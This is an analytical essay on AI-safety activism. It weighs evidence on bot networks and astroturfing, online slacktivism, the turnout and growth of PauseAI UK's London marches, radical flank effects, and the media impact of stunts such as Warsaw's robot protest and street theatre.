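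Wiblin writes that somebody is funding bot farms that produce enormous numbers of posts against AI regulation and that he encounters them every day, though he says he doesn't know for sure who is paying. The best-documented network only partly fits his description. Model Republic's *Hundreds of fake accounts defended Jensen Huang and attacked lawmakers* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog the Midas Project, identified more than 400 accounts that had posted thousands of times since November 2025. They mostly defended Nvidia's chip sales to China, but they also dismissed worries about AI and calls to slow the industry down.

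The watchdog traced the accounts to an Israeli influence operation that says it has closed. Nvidia told the watchdog it had recently learned of the accounts and hadn't been able to find out who was behind them. There is good evidence that a fake network took Nvidia's side, but not that Nvidia paid for it. People can run false identities by hand, so "bots" may be the wrong word.

The same watchdog has found other kinds of hidden promotion. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* (2026) found that more than 80 influencers had probably been paid to share largely pro-industry articles, some of which attacked "AI doomers", and that most didn't disclose it. In April, a supposed reporter named Michael Chen emailed Encode for comment on a Tennessee AI bill. Model Republic's *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026) concluded that he was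 a bot working for an AI-generated news site, and linked the site to a consulting firm used by Leading the Future, the industry's main super PAC. *Bleeding the Future*, a website run by the boycott campaign QuitGPT, repeats an allegation that the super PAC also ran an account called "Jonathan Doomer", which posed as an activist and called for violence. QuitGPT is campaigning against the super PAC, so the allegation needs independent confirmation.

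The opposite charge is that opposition to AI is manufactured. Da Rui and Fournes complain that parts of the industry portray local opponents of data centers as saboteurs or foreign plants. In August 2026, X said it had found 200,000 Chinese bot accounts, 200 of which had posted against AI data centers (Moon, 2026, *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*). OpenAI also investigated the network (Vero Patriot, 2026, *China-Linked Bot Farm Spread Anti-Data Center Content, X And OpenAI Find*).

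Those 200 accounts were 0.1% of the network. They amplified posts by real Americans, according to TechRadar's *X says it found and took down a Chinese bot farm* (2026), so the opposition existed before the bots joined. It also showed in November, when voters backed restrictions in nearly all ballot measures on data centers. The bot finding concerned data centers, not a pause, and no published investigation seems to have tied fake accounts to an AI safety group.

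Funding is also weak evidence for the charge. Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, over 160 times what PauseAI had spent in its first three years. AI safety groups are more vulnerable because of their email tools, since a critic who obtained a batch of AI-written emails could make real supporters look fake. The groups could protect themselves by telling offices that software helped draft the emails and keeping a record that each sender approved the text.

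### Whether small acts lead to larger ones

Critics call easy online support "slacktivism" and suspect that people who click a button feel they have done their part. The largest study of the question is *The Structure of Online Activism* (2014), by Kevin Lewis, Kurt Gray and Jens Meierhenrich. It examined the records of about 1.2 million members of the Save Darfur campaign on Facebook, which tried to stop mass killing in western Sudan. Fewer than one member in 400 ever donated through the page, and nearly three-quarters recruited nobody.

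These figures show that joining a page signals very little commitment. They don't show that joining replaced other action, because most members might have done nothing for Darfur otherwise. Some may have donated by other routes or written to politicians, which the Facebook records wouldn't capture.

Experiments are better at separating the two possibilities. For *The Nature of Slacktivism* (2014), Kirk Kristofferson, Katherine White and John Peloza offered people a free poppy, a symbol of support for war veterans. Some wore it where others could see it, and some took it away in an envelope. When asked for a donation soon afterwards, those who had taken the poppy privately gave more than those who wore it, who gave about as much as people who hadn't been offered one. The researchers argue that a public gesture satisfies the wish to look good, while a private one reminds people of what they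 value.

In another experiment, by Lee and Hsieh (2013), people who took an easy online action were more likely to donate to a related charity, according to *Analyzing the "Sleeping Giants" Activism Model in Brazil* (2021). Those who acted may have cared more to begin with, which would explain part of the difference. Neither experiment found that a small act made people do less for the same cause, but both measured small donations made soon afterwards, which take much less commitment than a year of volunteering.

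For AI safety groups, this favors emails to lawmakers over badges and profile pictures as a first step, and suggests asking for something larger straight away. PauseAI could test the idea on its own applicants by asking a random half to send an email before inviting them to a meeting, and inviting the other half directly. If 10% of one half and 15% of the other were still active three months later, the trial would need about 1,360 people, or roughly seven months of applications, to detect the difference reliably.

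## Pickets, vigils and marches

Turning up at a protest takes more effort than sending an email, and other people can see it. A picket stands outside a building, a vigil is a quiet gathering, and a march follows a route through the streets. Any of them might affect AI policy in four ways. Journalists may report the protest. Politicians may treat the crowd as a sign of what voters want. People who see the protest or the coverage may change their opinion of AI or of the campaigners. The participants may also become more committed.

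A protest of twenty people can strengthen the participants' commitment and sometimes get into the news. It is unlikely to convince a politician that voters care about the issue, which probably takes hundreds or thousands of people. The protesters' behavior may influence bystanders more than their number does.

### What a couple of dozen people can do

On September 17, 2026, about two dozen people rallied in San Francisco outside Dreamforce, the software company Salesforce's annual conference, which reporters were already covering. The local television station KTVU ran a story about the rally that morning, *'Stop the AI Race' rally outside Dreamforce in San Francisco* (Torrez, 2026). That evening it ran another on the end of the conference, *Dreamforce 2026 comes to a close but AI debate rages on* (Kafton, 2026), which described AI as the topic on everybody's mind.

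An earlier protest had the same advantage. In May 2023, a small group demonstrated at University College London while OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking there. Altman had met the prime minister the day before, so journalists already wanted to write about AI policy, and many outlets mentioned the protest.

Research on older protests suggests that media coverage is unusual. In *Images of Protest* (1996), John McCarthy, Clark McPhail and Jackie Smith compared police records of demonstrations in Washington in 1982 and 1991 with reports in two newspapers and on three television networks. The media covered only a small fraction of the demonstrations. Large ones had a much better chance of coverage, as did those on a subject already in the news. A group that can't bring a large crowd may therefore do better to protest when its subject is in the news. The rally at the Capitol in April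 2026, which drew little outside attention, had neither a large crowd nor a subject already in the news.

Small protests against genetically modified crops also got a good deal of coverage in Europe in the late 1990s, and from 1999 Europe approved no new modified crops for several years. But those campaigners had advantages that AI campaigners mostly lack. Green parties sat in several national governments, individual countries could impose their own bans, and the mad cow crisis had made people anxious about food. The protests may have contributed to the halt in approvals without being its main cause.

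A small protest can also affect the people who take part. The best evidence comes from Hong Kong, where Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues paid randomly chosen university students to help estimate the crowd size at a pro-democracy march, which meant attending it. *Persistent Political Engagement* (2021) reports that these students were more likely to attend a later march, but only if enough of their classmates had also received the offer. A local PauseAI group that travels to a march together may therefore keep more of its members than one whose members arrive separately.

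Some time after the London march of February 2026, PauseAI UK's director, Joseph Miller, estimated that about 20 volunteers spent more than three hours a month working behind the scenes and that perhaps 100 people would fairly reliably come to an event when asked. It isn't known how many of them became active because of a protest, so one can't say how much the marches contributed to this continuing involvement.

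### What politicians infer from a crowd

The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that protesters try to display four qualities, which scholars abbreviate as WUNC:

- worthiness, such as sober behavior or the presence of respected people
- unity, such as shared slogans and a single demand
- numbers
- commitment, such as turning out in bad weather or accepting a personal cost

For *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave tested all four on Belgian national and regional politicians. They showed the politicians television news items about a demonstration, edited so that the protesters displayed more or less of each quality. The items affected how important the politicians considered the issue, what position they took and what they said they intended to do. Numbers and unity had the most influence. The politicians' existing views also mattered a great deal.

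The experiments recorded only what politicians told researchers, and a politician who says she intends to raise an issue may never do it. Still, few studies of protest involve real politicians, and these experiments point to a difficulty for AI safety groups. The easiest way to make a march larger is to invite groups with other concerns, but that makes it less unified.

The London march of February 28, 2026, which PauseAI organized with Pull the Plug and other groups, shows both effects. According to PauseAI's press release (2026), the marchers wanted the chief executives of leading AI companies to publicly support a pause. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reports more varied concerns. Many participants talked about data centers and water use, three picture-book makers were worried about AI copying their work, and one musician wanted licenses for legitimate uses of AI.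 One speaker hardly mentioned AI and talked about corporate power instead. A minister watching the march could conclude that many people dislike AI companies, but not that three hundred people wanted a pause.

The march of November 21, organized by PauseAI UK, was larger and seems to have been more united. Anadolu's *Rreziku i zhdukjes njerëzore* quotes three marchers, aged 24, 33 and 60, who all talked about the danger of human extinction or losing control of AI. Two of them called for development to stop, which was also the organizers' demand, though three people chosen by a reporter are not a representative sample.

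Even a thousand marchers may not impress an individual MP, because if they were spread evenly over Britain's 650 constituencies, only one or two would come from each. An MP would probably pay more attention to five constituents who asked for an appointment. The march, which ended at Downing Street, makes more sense as a message to the prime minister.

Politicians may also discount people they expect to protest anyway. *A Signaling Model of Informative and Manipulative Political Action* (Lohmann, 1993) presents a mathematical model in which a leader learns from the size of a protest but little from extremists, who turn out whatever the facts are. If the model is right, a hundred people at their first protest tell a leader more than a hundred veterans. PauseAI UK says many of its members had never been involved in grassroots campaigning before, which could help if politicians notice.

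### The London marches

Two people attended PauseAI UK's first protest, outside Google DeepMind's office in 2023, Miller told Foot (2026) in *Extinction fear boost for Pause AI*. By November 2026, the group's protests had grown several hundredfold.

| Protest in London | Approximate turnout | Source of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| First protest, 2023 | 2 | PauseAI UK's director |
| Protests from late 2023 to early 2025 | 20 to 40 | A critic's reading of PauseAI UK's data |
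| June 2025 | 75 | The same critic |
| February 28, 2026, with Pull the Plug | 300 | Organizers' estimate of the peak |
| November 21, 2026 | 1,000 | PauseAI |

The later figures are quite uncertain. For February, Pull the Plug estimated 500 over the whole day, including the discussion afterwards. A volunteer writing in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026) remembered marching with thousands. Miller explained that people arrive and leave at different times, and in February the crowd was too long for anyone to see all at once. He still thought 300 was reasonably cautious.

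*Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) reports around 1,000 protesters at a November rally that PauseAI described as its largest. *Jóvenes marchan en Londres para exigir una pausa a la IA*, in the Caracas newspaper Ciudad CCS, also reports about a thousand, most of them young, but does not identify who counted them. Anadolu's *İngiltere'de yüzlerce eylemci yapay zekaya yönelik daha sert düzenlemeler istedi* reports only that hundreds came. All three reports are consistent with a crowd of 800 or 900.

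Other cities have had smaller marches. The novelist Robin Sloan (2026) joined one in San Francisco in July and estimated the crowd in the low hundreds. There was a marching band, and he found the mood goofy and polite. As the march passed a baseball stadium during a game, he thought that most of the fans inside probably agreed with the protesters more than with the AI companies. If he was right, the marchers mainly needed to convince those fans that the issue was worth an afternoon of their time.

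### Testing the seven-month doubling

If attendance at PauseAI UK's protests really doubles every seven months, turnout after *t* months should be:

turnout = starting turnout × 2^(t ÷ 7)

The two marches of 2026 were nearly nine months apart. The formula multiplies turnout by about 2.44 in nine months, so a crowd of 300 should have grown to about 730. A critic would leave out the half who came with Pull the Plug, which lowers the base to 150 and the prediction to about 365.

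The doubling time calculated from the two marches depends on the starting figure and on how many people came in November. The last column assumes that "hundreds" meant 500.

| February base | Prediction for November | Doubling time if 1,000 came | Doubling time if 500 came |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300, the whole march | About 730 | 5.2 months | 12 months |
| 150, PauseAI's half | About 365 | 3.3 months | 5.2 months |

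By PauseAI's own count, turnout grew faster than predicted, whether the base is the whole February march or the smaller figure of 150. It grew more slowly than predicted only if the whole February march is compared with a much lower count for November. The smaller base is probably fairer, because PauseAI UK organized the November march and Pull the Plug held its own on December 5, which drew hundreds more. But Miller considers 150 a little low, since many people in February supported both groups, and some Pull the Plug supporters presumably came in November too.

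Beating the prediction doesn't show that the rule was right. The seven-month figure depends on counting everyone in February 2026. Growth from about 20 people in late 2023 to 300 that February is nearly four doublings in 27 months, or one every seven months. If the February count is 150 instead, there were nearly three doublings, or one every nine months.

The critic also pointed out that turnout hadn't risen steadily: it was about the same in November 2023 and May 2024, and unexpectedly low in February 2025. Miller replied that the objections were basically valid and that nobody should take seven months as a precise number. He only meant that the protests were growing faster and faster. He blamed himself for the low turnout in February 2025, saying he had been busy and put less work into that protest, and said attendance always depended strongly on organizing effort. If so, the turnout figures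 partly reflect how hard the organizers worked, and a politician who treats them as a measure of public concern would be misreading them.

The autumn's news makes November's turnout even harder to interpret. Jacob Coxon resigned between the two marches. A few days later, when PauseAI UK protested outside Downing Street, Miller told Foot that growth had been fairly steady for three years and then everything had suddenly changed. Foot reports that tens of thousands of people had signed up to the campaign in recent days, but doesn't say who counted them or what they had signed up for. Even if only 20,000 people had signed up, the thousand marchers in November would equal 5% of that number. Such a burst of interest could fill one march without changing the long-term trend, so the next few marches will be a better test of the rule.

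The September protest also shows how hard it is to tell whether a protest prompted a politician's words. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) linked the protest to Evan Hubinger's warning. According to Foot, the prime minister's deputy, Louise Haigh, told a trade union congress in Brighton on the day of the protest that the government needed to heed the warnings of people at the forefront of developing AI. That description fits Coxon and Hubinger much better than the protesters at the gates of Downing Street.

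PauseAI UK aimed for a march at least twice as large as February's and, by its own count, easily exceeded that. Reaching the million marchers in its more ambitious scenario would take another ten doublings, or almost six years at seven months each. That is why the scenario relies on an AI disaster to bring out most of the people.

### What the Tea Party rallies changed

The best-known evidence that marches can affect policy is the rain study of the Tea Party rallies. Madestam and colleagues found that places with good weather on the day of the rallies went on to have a stronger local Tea Party movement, more public support for its positions and more Republican votes in the 2010 midterm elections. Members of Congress from districts with large rallies also voted more conservatively. The rallies therefore seem to have worked through at least three of the four routes: strengthening participants'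 commitment, changing other people's views and influencing politicians.

An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appeared in The American Prospect, estimated that each protester brought the Republicans seven to fourteen extra votes. The published version reports only that the number was well above one. Most of those votes must have come from people who did not attend the protests, perhaps because the protesters later organized their neighbors.

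By the same estimate, a single march in London would have much less leverage. If each of a thousand marchers moved seven to fourteen votes, the total would be 7,000 to 14,000, or an average of 11 to 22 in each of the 650 constituencies, which would rarely decide a seat. Unlike Tea Party supporters, these voters would also have no obvious party to support, because no major British party proposes to pause AI.

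The Tea Party's strength was the number of its rallies. They averaged some 800 or 900 people each, close to PauseAI's count for its November march and no more than PauseAI UK can now gather in London, but there was one near almost every member of Congress. A group that wants to copy the Tea Party should probably spread its next thousand marchers across twenty towns where no one has protested about AI before. It would lose the large London crowd that journalists and ministers notice, so the choice depends on whether the group wants to influence the government or individual lawmakers.

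The Tea Party also had sympathetic national television coverage and a well-funded network of allies, which AI safety groups can't count on. The rain study shows what rallies added to that support, and without it they might have added much less.

### The charge that pickets look fringe

Some people who work on AI safety think protests do more harm than good. In a debate on a forum for effective altruism, a movement that has funded much AI safety research, one critic called PauseAI's actions juvenile stunts that make the whole field look less serious. He cited a video in which protesters chanted that OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral "suck" and that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was reckless. He expected onlookers who knew little about AI to find this ridiculous. Another commenter compared AI policy to professional soccer and protesters to amateurs who wander onto the pitch and force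 the professionals to spend their energy guarding against mistakes.

Defenders replied that calling an executive reckless is mild by the standards of protest. One thought the professionals weren't making a serious effort to win. PauseAI volunteers added that their protests are legal and not disruptive, and one who had attended two of them reported almost entirely friendly reactions from passers-by. PauseAI UK argues more broadly that many people are already worried and that somebody has to make that worry visible to governments.

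The critics have a point about very small protests, because politicians who judge an issue partly by crowd size may see twenty people outside an AI company and conclude that only twenty people care. Pickets that small make more sense for getting into a news story or training new volunteers than for showing public demand. By November this criticism was harder to make of PauseAI UK, since a thousand people is a respectable march for a cause that had almost no organized supporters three years earlier. Many more people had also heard AI researchers give the same warning, so the marchers sounded less eccentric.

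Experiments on how people react to protests have mostly compared peaceful tactics with extreme ones. In one experiment from *The Activist's Dilemma* (2020), by Matthew Feinberg, Robb Willer and Chloe Kovacheff, participants read about an invented animal rights group that either marched peacefully or broke the law, for example by breaking into a testing laboratory. Average support for the group was 3.07 on the researchers' scale among those who read about the peaceful march, and 2.60 and 2.62 among those who read about two levels of extreme action. Extreme action seemed to reduce support because participants identified less with the activists. The researchers found the same pattern with Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests, but activists they surveyed believed that extreme tactics win support.

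These results count against blockades more than against pickets. The peaceful march was the most popular version, but every group in this experiment read about a protest, so it can't show whether peaceful marches help. It also mainly measured support for the activists, and people can dislike protesters but still agree with them, or first hear of an issue through a protest that irritates them. The experiment on anti-Trump protests also found some damage to the cause, but opinions of Trump were already polarized in a way that opinions of AI are not.

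Evidence from real elections supports the same conclusion. In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), one of the studies Dickens reviews, Omar Wasow examined Black-led protests in the 1960s. He estimates that nonviolent protests raised the Democratic share of the presidential vote in nearby counties by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points, while violent protests in 1968 shifted white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 points. These findings suggest that PauseAI's commitment to nonviolence is tactically sound as well as ethical.

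### Radical flanks

A movement's radicals can also affect how people see its moderates, which scholars call a radical flank effect. The radicals can help the moderates by making them seem reasonable by comparison, or hurt them if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals do. StopAI has blockaded AI companies and one of its co-founders went on hunger strike, so PauseAI and ControlAI might gain or lose from actions they had no part in.

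*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), by Brent Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about a moderate group in the animal rights or climate movement, alongside another group that was either moderate or radical. They supported the first group more when the other used radical tactics, but radical demands alone did not have this effect. On that evidence, StopAI's blockades might make PauseAI's marches look moderate, but its demand for a permanent ban wouldn't do the same for a pause.

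A study of Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, suggests that this can happen outside an experiment. In November 2022, its members climbed gantries over the M25, the motorway around London, and stopped traffic for several days. Markus Ostarek and colleagues surveyed about 1,400 people before and after, and published the results as *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). The share who supported Friends of the Earth, a much more conventional group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and the rise was linked to greater awareness of Just Stop Oil. Support for climate policies did not clearly change.

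The gain of 2.6 points is small, and everyone surveyed lived through the same week, so other events could explain it. A United Nations climate summit was under way and could have improved people's opinion of environmental groups in general. The link with awareness of Just Stop Oil makes the flank effect more plausible, but people following the climate news would have heard more about both groups.

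Other research finds that radicals harm moderate groups with similar aims. Jordi Muñoz and Eva Anduiza (2019), in *'If a fight starts, watch the crowd'*, used a survey that was under way in Barcelona when riots broke out over the eviction of squatters in May 2016. Support for 15-M, a largely peaceful movement against austerity, was about 12 points lower among people interviewed after the riots. Erica Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) compared nonviolent campaigns around the world over more than a century. They found that fewer people tended to join a campaign when an armed group was fighting for the same cause, which made the campaign less likely to succeed.

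Violence may explain part of the difference. Just Stop Oil's blockade was disruptive but peaceful, while the Barcelona protesters clashed with police. But violence can't explain all of it, because some of the radicals in Simpson and colleagues' experiments were violent or destroyed property. It probably also matters whether people can tell the groups apart. The online experiments described two separate groups, and Friends of the Earth was already well known in Britain. 15-M was a loose movement with no clear membership, so people could easily associate it with the riots.

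AI safety groups look more like 15-M in this respect. Most people have probably never heard of PauseAI or StopAI, and the two names are easy to confuse. If a blockade went badly, many voters might remember only that anti-AI protesters had caused trouble. Lawmakers who have met ControlAI's advisors are less likely to lump the groups together, so a positive effect seems more plausible among politicians than among the public.

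Nobody seems to have tested this with AI safety groups, although a survey experiment would be cheap. Researchers could show some people a news report about a StopAI blockade and others an unrelated story, then ask everyone how much they support PauseAI. Half of each group would read a description of PauseAI first, and the other half would see only its name. If the blockade report reduced support only among people who saw just the name, PauseAI would have good reason to put more effort into explaining how it differs from StopAI.

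## Costumes, street theatre, projections and other visual actions

Most people who hear about a protest see only a photograph, a headline and a caption, so some volunteers plan the photograph first. They wear costumes, act out a scene, build a large prop or project an image onto a wall. They hope an unusual picture will get a small group more coverage than its size would otherwise attract, and convey part of their argument to people who never read the article.

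Making an argument with a picture is hard. Amnesty International UK advises campaigners that their scene has to be clear to a passer-by or a press photographer as well as to themselves. Volunteers can check this by showing a few strangers a picture of the rehearsal and asking what the people in it want. Even a clear picture may not win support, since people can understand a stunt and still disagree.

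### From an idea to a newspaper photograph

In June 2025, PauseAI accused Google DeepMind of releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model without the testing report that Google's safety commitments called for. A missing report is hard to photograph, so on June 30 volunteers staged a mock trial of the company outside its London office, with a judge and jury. Even someone who knows nothing about AI can tell from a trial that somebody is accused of breaking a rule.

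For usable pictures, PauseAI's guide to organizing protests recommends large letters, few words and a relevant background, such as a company's logo. It also recommends cropping photos tightly so that the crowd looks denser, and keeping swear words off signs because the media often won't publish them. Volunteers who want to build a big prop can apply for a small grant.

The organizers had a narrow message. PauseAI's *The Google DeepMind Protest* (2025) sums it up as "Stick to your commitments" and lists three demands: that Google DeepMind define when a model counts as deployed, publish a timetable for its safety reports, and name the government agencies and outside testers that examine each model.

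The local newspaper reported little of this. The photo caption in Loubser's *Stark warning from protesters calling for AI pause* says only that PauseAI protesters were outside Google's offices. A line under the headline mentions the mock trial, but the article opens with the warning that everybody could be wiped out. Loubser doesn't mention the broken promises until the fifth paragraph and leaves out the three demands.

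The protesters were partly responsible for the coverage's focus on extinction. One told Loubser that AI would kill "you and your kids", and another said it was incredibly likely that everyone would die. Reporters nearly always prefer such quotes to a remark about reporting timetables. PauseAI may not have minded, since it also wants people to hear about extinction, but a group that wants coverage of a specific accusation needs its speakers to stick to that accusation.

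The accusation came across better in other coverage. Business Insider described the judge and jury and put the broken promises in its headline. Google DeepMind's spokesperson also answered Loubser with a statement about testing and reporting, so the company had understood the charge. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that British politicians made the same accusation in an open letter two months later, but the letter could have gathered its signatures without any street theatre.

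### Thirty robots in Warsaw

The most widely covered stunt of 2026 was a robot protest in Warsaw, which was not organized by an AI safety group. On September 7, organizers lined up around 30 humanoid and doglike robots outside Poland's digital affairs ministry. The robots waved flags and marched in circles while loudspeakers played chants such as "Don't wait, regulate", according to The Straits Times' *Robots take to Warsaw streets to protest rampant AI* (2026). One of the organizers, Grzegorz Kuliś, said the robots were there to show what such machines can already do, and therefore how urgent the problem is, and the image conveys this without explanation.

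It got a lot of attention. The news agency AFP sent the story around the world, and Euronews' *Robot revolt?* (2026) appeared in at least eight languages. AFP's report came out the day before Jacob Coxon resigned, so the surge of interest after his post can't explain the attention.

The coverage also conveyed much of the message. Euronews put the demand for stricter rules in its headline, and TechSpot's *In a bizarre twist, robots protest in Poland* (2026) reported that the protest was about jobs. The Polish technology site Instalki treated the event more as a curiosity and filed the story under entertainment. In *Roboty protestowały w stolicy. Warszawa pierwsza przeżyła bunt maszyn?*, Malinowski (2026) asked whether Warsaw had lived through the first revolt of the machines.

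The protest attracted much more attention than visible support. A day later, the organizers' website had 61 signatures, according to Notes From Poland's *Robots "protest" in Warsaw to demand regulation of AI and automation* (2026). One day is a short time to collect signatures, but the story had already gone around the world. The campaign came from Delta Robots, a company that rents out robots for events, and Kuliś admitted that it had public relations value for the firm.

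The digital affairs minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, came out to meet the organizers, which is rare for a picket of 30 people. He told them that his department was working on regulations. InternetUA's *У Варшаві роботів залучили до акції за регулювання ШІ* (2026) reports that he also announced plans for a committee on AI development and safety, though he had presumably been planning it before the protest.

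### Giant heads in London

On December 5, 2026, giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg led the March Against the Machines from the BBC's headquarters to Downing Street. Extinction Rebellion and Pull the Plug organized the march. Mills reports that some placards read "Stop AI before it stops us". In India, Kumar (2026) described the heads to Telugu readers in *ఏఐ వద్దంటూ రోడ్డెక్కిన జనం*, a report about lost jobs, inequality and the decisions of big companies.

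Pull The Plug's *Sign Up to March Against The Machines* objects to "Big Tech's undemocratic control of AI", and giant likenesses of two billionaires convey that objection well. Most people can recognize Musk from across a street, but probably not the people who run Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The sign-up form also invites volunteers to help with art, craft, music or film, so making props gives a role to people who might never write to an MP.

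The same heads would be a poor fit for PauseAI. A viewer could conclude that AI would be fine if nicer people owned it, whereas PauseAI thinks nobody yet knows how to control superintelligence. *Thoughts on the Pause AI protest*, a participant's account of an earlier march that PauseAI organized with another group, raises this concern. The participant would feel better about having attended if journalists wrote about extinction, and sad if they wrote about "Billionaire Tech CEOs Bad", which seemed to be the event's main theme.

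### Installations and projections

The best-known art installation about AI risk is probably the Misalignment Museum, which opened in San Francisco in March 2023. Its curator, Audrey Kim, imagined a future in which an AI has killed most people, regretted it and built a memorial. A sign carried an apology to visitors for "killing most of humanity". One sculpture showed two people made of paperclips embracing. It alludes to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that is told to make paperclips and turns everything it can reach, including people, into paperclips.

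Museum visitors have time to read a label explaining the sculpture's reference, but newspaper readers who see a photograph without a good caption would see only an odd pair of people hugging. The exhibition also included no demands for lawmakers, so it is hard to say what would have counted as success.

Well-documented projections by AI safety groups are hard to find. Other campaigners use projections because a few people with a powerful projector can fill the side of a famous building. In September 2025, the British group Led By Donkeys projected images of Donald Trump and the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein onto Windsor Castle during Trump's state visit. The pictures appeared around the world, and police arrested four people. An AI group could project onto a company's office a short quotation from its chief executive about the risk of extinction. Photos of the projection would include the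 words, so a vague caption would matter less.

### When editors reuse the picture

A protest photograph can keep appearing long after the protest. Photographers sell their pictures through agencies such as Getty Images, and editors can use them to illustrate general stories about AI.

Protesters have no control over which story their picture illustrates. In April 2026, *Anti-AI sentiment is on the rise* (Nolan, 2026) reported that hostility to AI was starting to turn violent. The caption of the agency photograph above the article described a growing public backlash to AI but named neither the group nor its demand. A reader could easily have taken the people in the picture for part of the violence. *The Rage at OpenAI Has Grown So Immense* (Landymore) used an agency picture of a young person holding a sign. Its caption did identify OpenAI as the target of the protest, but left out what the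 protester wanted from the company.

PauseAI's guide asks volunteers to use the group's name, logo and orange color on signs. This gives the group some protection in press photos, because an editor can replace the caption but will usually leave the words on a sign alone. But an unflattering story may then carry the group's name.

### Research on activist art

For *Does Activist Art Have the Capacity to Raise Awareness in Audiences?* (2021), Laura Kim Sommer and Christian Klöckner collected 874 responses to 37 works of art shown around the 2015 Paris climate summit. They grouped the works by the emotions people reported. One group, "the challenging dystopia", mostly provoked unpleasant feelings. The works that moved people most and made them think most belonged to a small group, "the awesome solution", which showed beautiful images of nature along with ways to solve environmental problems.

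The survey is limited because people answered just after seeing the art, there was no comparison group, and those who go to see climate art probably already care about the climate. Paintings and sculptures may also affect people differently from two minutes of street theatre.

Still, the finding is awkward for AI safety groups, because nearly all their images show a threat or a villain. They could show a solution instead. For example, two volunteers dressed as the American and Chinese presidents could sign an oversized treaty outside an embassy. A photographer would understand the scene immediately, and it would counter the assumption that nothing can stop the AI race.

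For *Pollution Pods* (2019), Sommer and other colleagues surveyed 2,662 visitors to a set of connected domes in which the artist Michael Pinsky had recreated the air of several cities. Visitors' intentions to act on climate change were slightly stronger afterwards, but the researchers found no sign that the visit made people more likely to accept an offer to track their own emissions. An AI group that draws a crowd with a prop should therefore give people something to do on the spot, such as phoning a lawmaker, while they still feel like doing it.

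### What the soup-throwing protests did

In October 2022, two members of Just Stop Oil threw tomato soup at Van Gogh's *Sunflowers* in London's National Gallery. Glass protected the painting, but the soup did some damage to the frame, and a court later sent both women to prison. The action drew enormous attention but made a weak argument, because people can't tell from a picture of soup on a painting that the protesters want to stop oil drilling. One of the women had to explain the connection in a speech.

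In Shawn Patterson and Michael Mann's survey *Public Disapproval of Disruptive Climate Change Protests* (2022), 46% of American respondents said that disruptive but nonviolent tactics, such as blocking traffic and damaging art, lowered their support for action on climate change. Another 13% said the tactics raised their support, and 40% reported no effect. However, people are poor judges of what changes their minds, and some of the 46% may have opposed climate action anyway.

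Experiments suggest that such protests damage their cause less than polls about the protesters imply. Colin Davis, a psychologist at the University of Bristol, described several in The Conversation a week after the soup protest. He and his colleagues gave randomly chosen people more or less flattering accounts of nonviolent protests. Unflattering accounts made people like the protesters less but didn't change their support for the protesters' demands. None of these experiments tested throwing soup at a painting, but they show why a poll about the protesters can't settle whether the protest reduced support for the cause.

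PauseAI tells volunteers that there is no evidence that nonviolent protests backfire. This is too strong, because people can turn against nonviolent activists even if they don't turn against the cause, and being disliked hurts a small group that needs recruits and meetings. But PauseAI's own stunts are legal and don't damage anything, so they are much more likely to amuse people than to anger them.

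### Whether a joke makes the danger seem unserious

Costumes and street theatre risk making people laugh at a warning that everyone might die. Science fiction has already taught people to picture dangerous AI, usually as a hostile humanoid robot. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, warned in *Portrayals and Perceptions of AI and Why They Matter* (2018) that too much emphasis on humanoid machines could lead to misinformed debate. Most of the systems that worry AI safety groups are software in data centers. A volunteer in a cardboard robot suit may get into the newspaper but also confirm a reader's belief that the worry comes from films.

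Da Rui and Fournes describe PauseAI's protests as "mainstream-coded", and the group's protest guide warns volunteers that some people already think they are crazy. The guide also suggests warming up with ridiculous dances, which could undermine the mainstream image if photographed.

Critics made use of the robots. On September 21, the conservative blog Legal Insurrection published Eastman's *Manufactured AI Panic Hits the Streets, Complete With T-Shirts, Marching Robots* (2026). The article grouped together a small march past OpenAI and Anthropic, a protest at OpenAI's office in Bellevue, near Seattle, and the robots in Warsaw. Five days later, the conservative site HotAir shared it under the same headline, with a summary by Welborn (2026) that described a single "small AI protest with custom tees and robots". Anyone who read only the summary would have thought the American marchers had brought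 the robots.

The marchers could hardly have prevented this, since a Polish company had staged the robots on another continent. The robots made the marchers easier to mock but were probably not the reason for the mockery. Eastman also called their warnings apocalyptic, and someone who finds the idea of extinction absurd could mock them without the robots.

The word "manufactured" may do more harm than the ridicule. It fits the Warsaw protest fairly well, because a company with something to sell supplied the protesters. In America the headline's evidence is matching T-shirts, which any group can order. Even sympathetic people wonder about money when a protest looks polished. Sloan, who enjoyed the San Francisco march in July, asked in passing who had paid for the marching band. Props that volunteers have obviously made don't raise that question.

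Humor can also help. Cycling UK's *How to organise a campaign stunt or action* recommends costumes, inflatables and jokes because they attract attention and make people smile, which may lead them to stop and talk. *All Joking Aside* (2007), a study by Robin Nabi, Emily Moyer-Gusé and Sahara Byrne, partly supports this. Comedians' routines about social issues held people's attention and made them less inclined to argue back, but people also discounted the message because they saw it as only a joke.

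In *Pathways of Influence in Emotional Appeals* (2018), Christofer Skurka and colleagues showed young adults videos about climate change and found a similar trade-off. A funny video and a frightening one both made viewers more willing to take part in activism, but the frightening one did more to make climate change seem dangerous. Since most people already worry about AI, a joke that gets some of them to join may help a local group more than another frightening picture.

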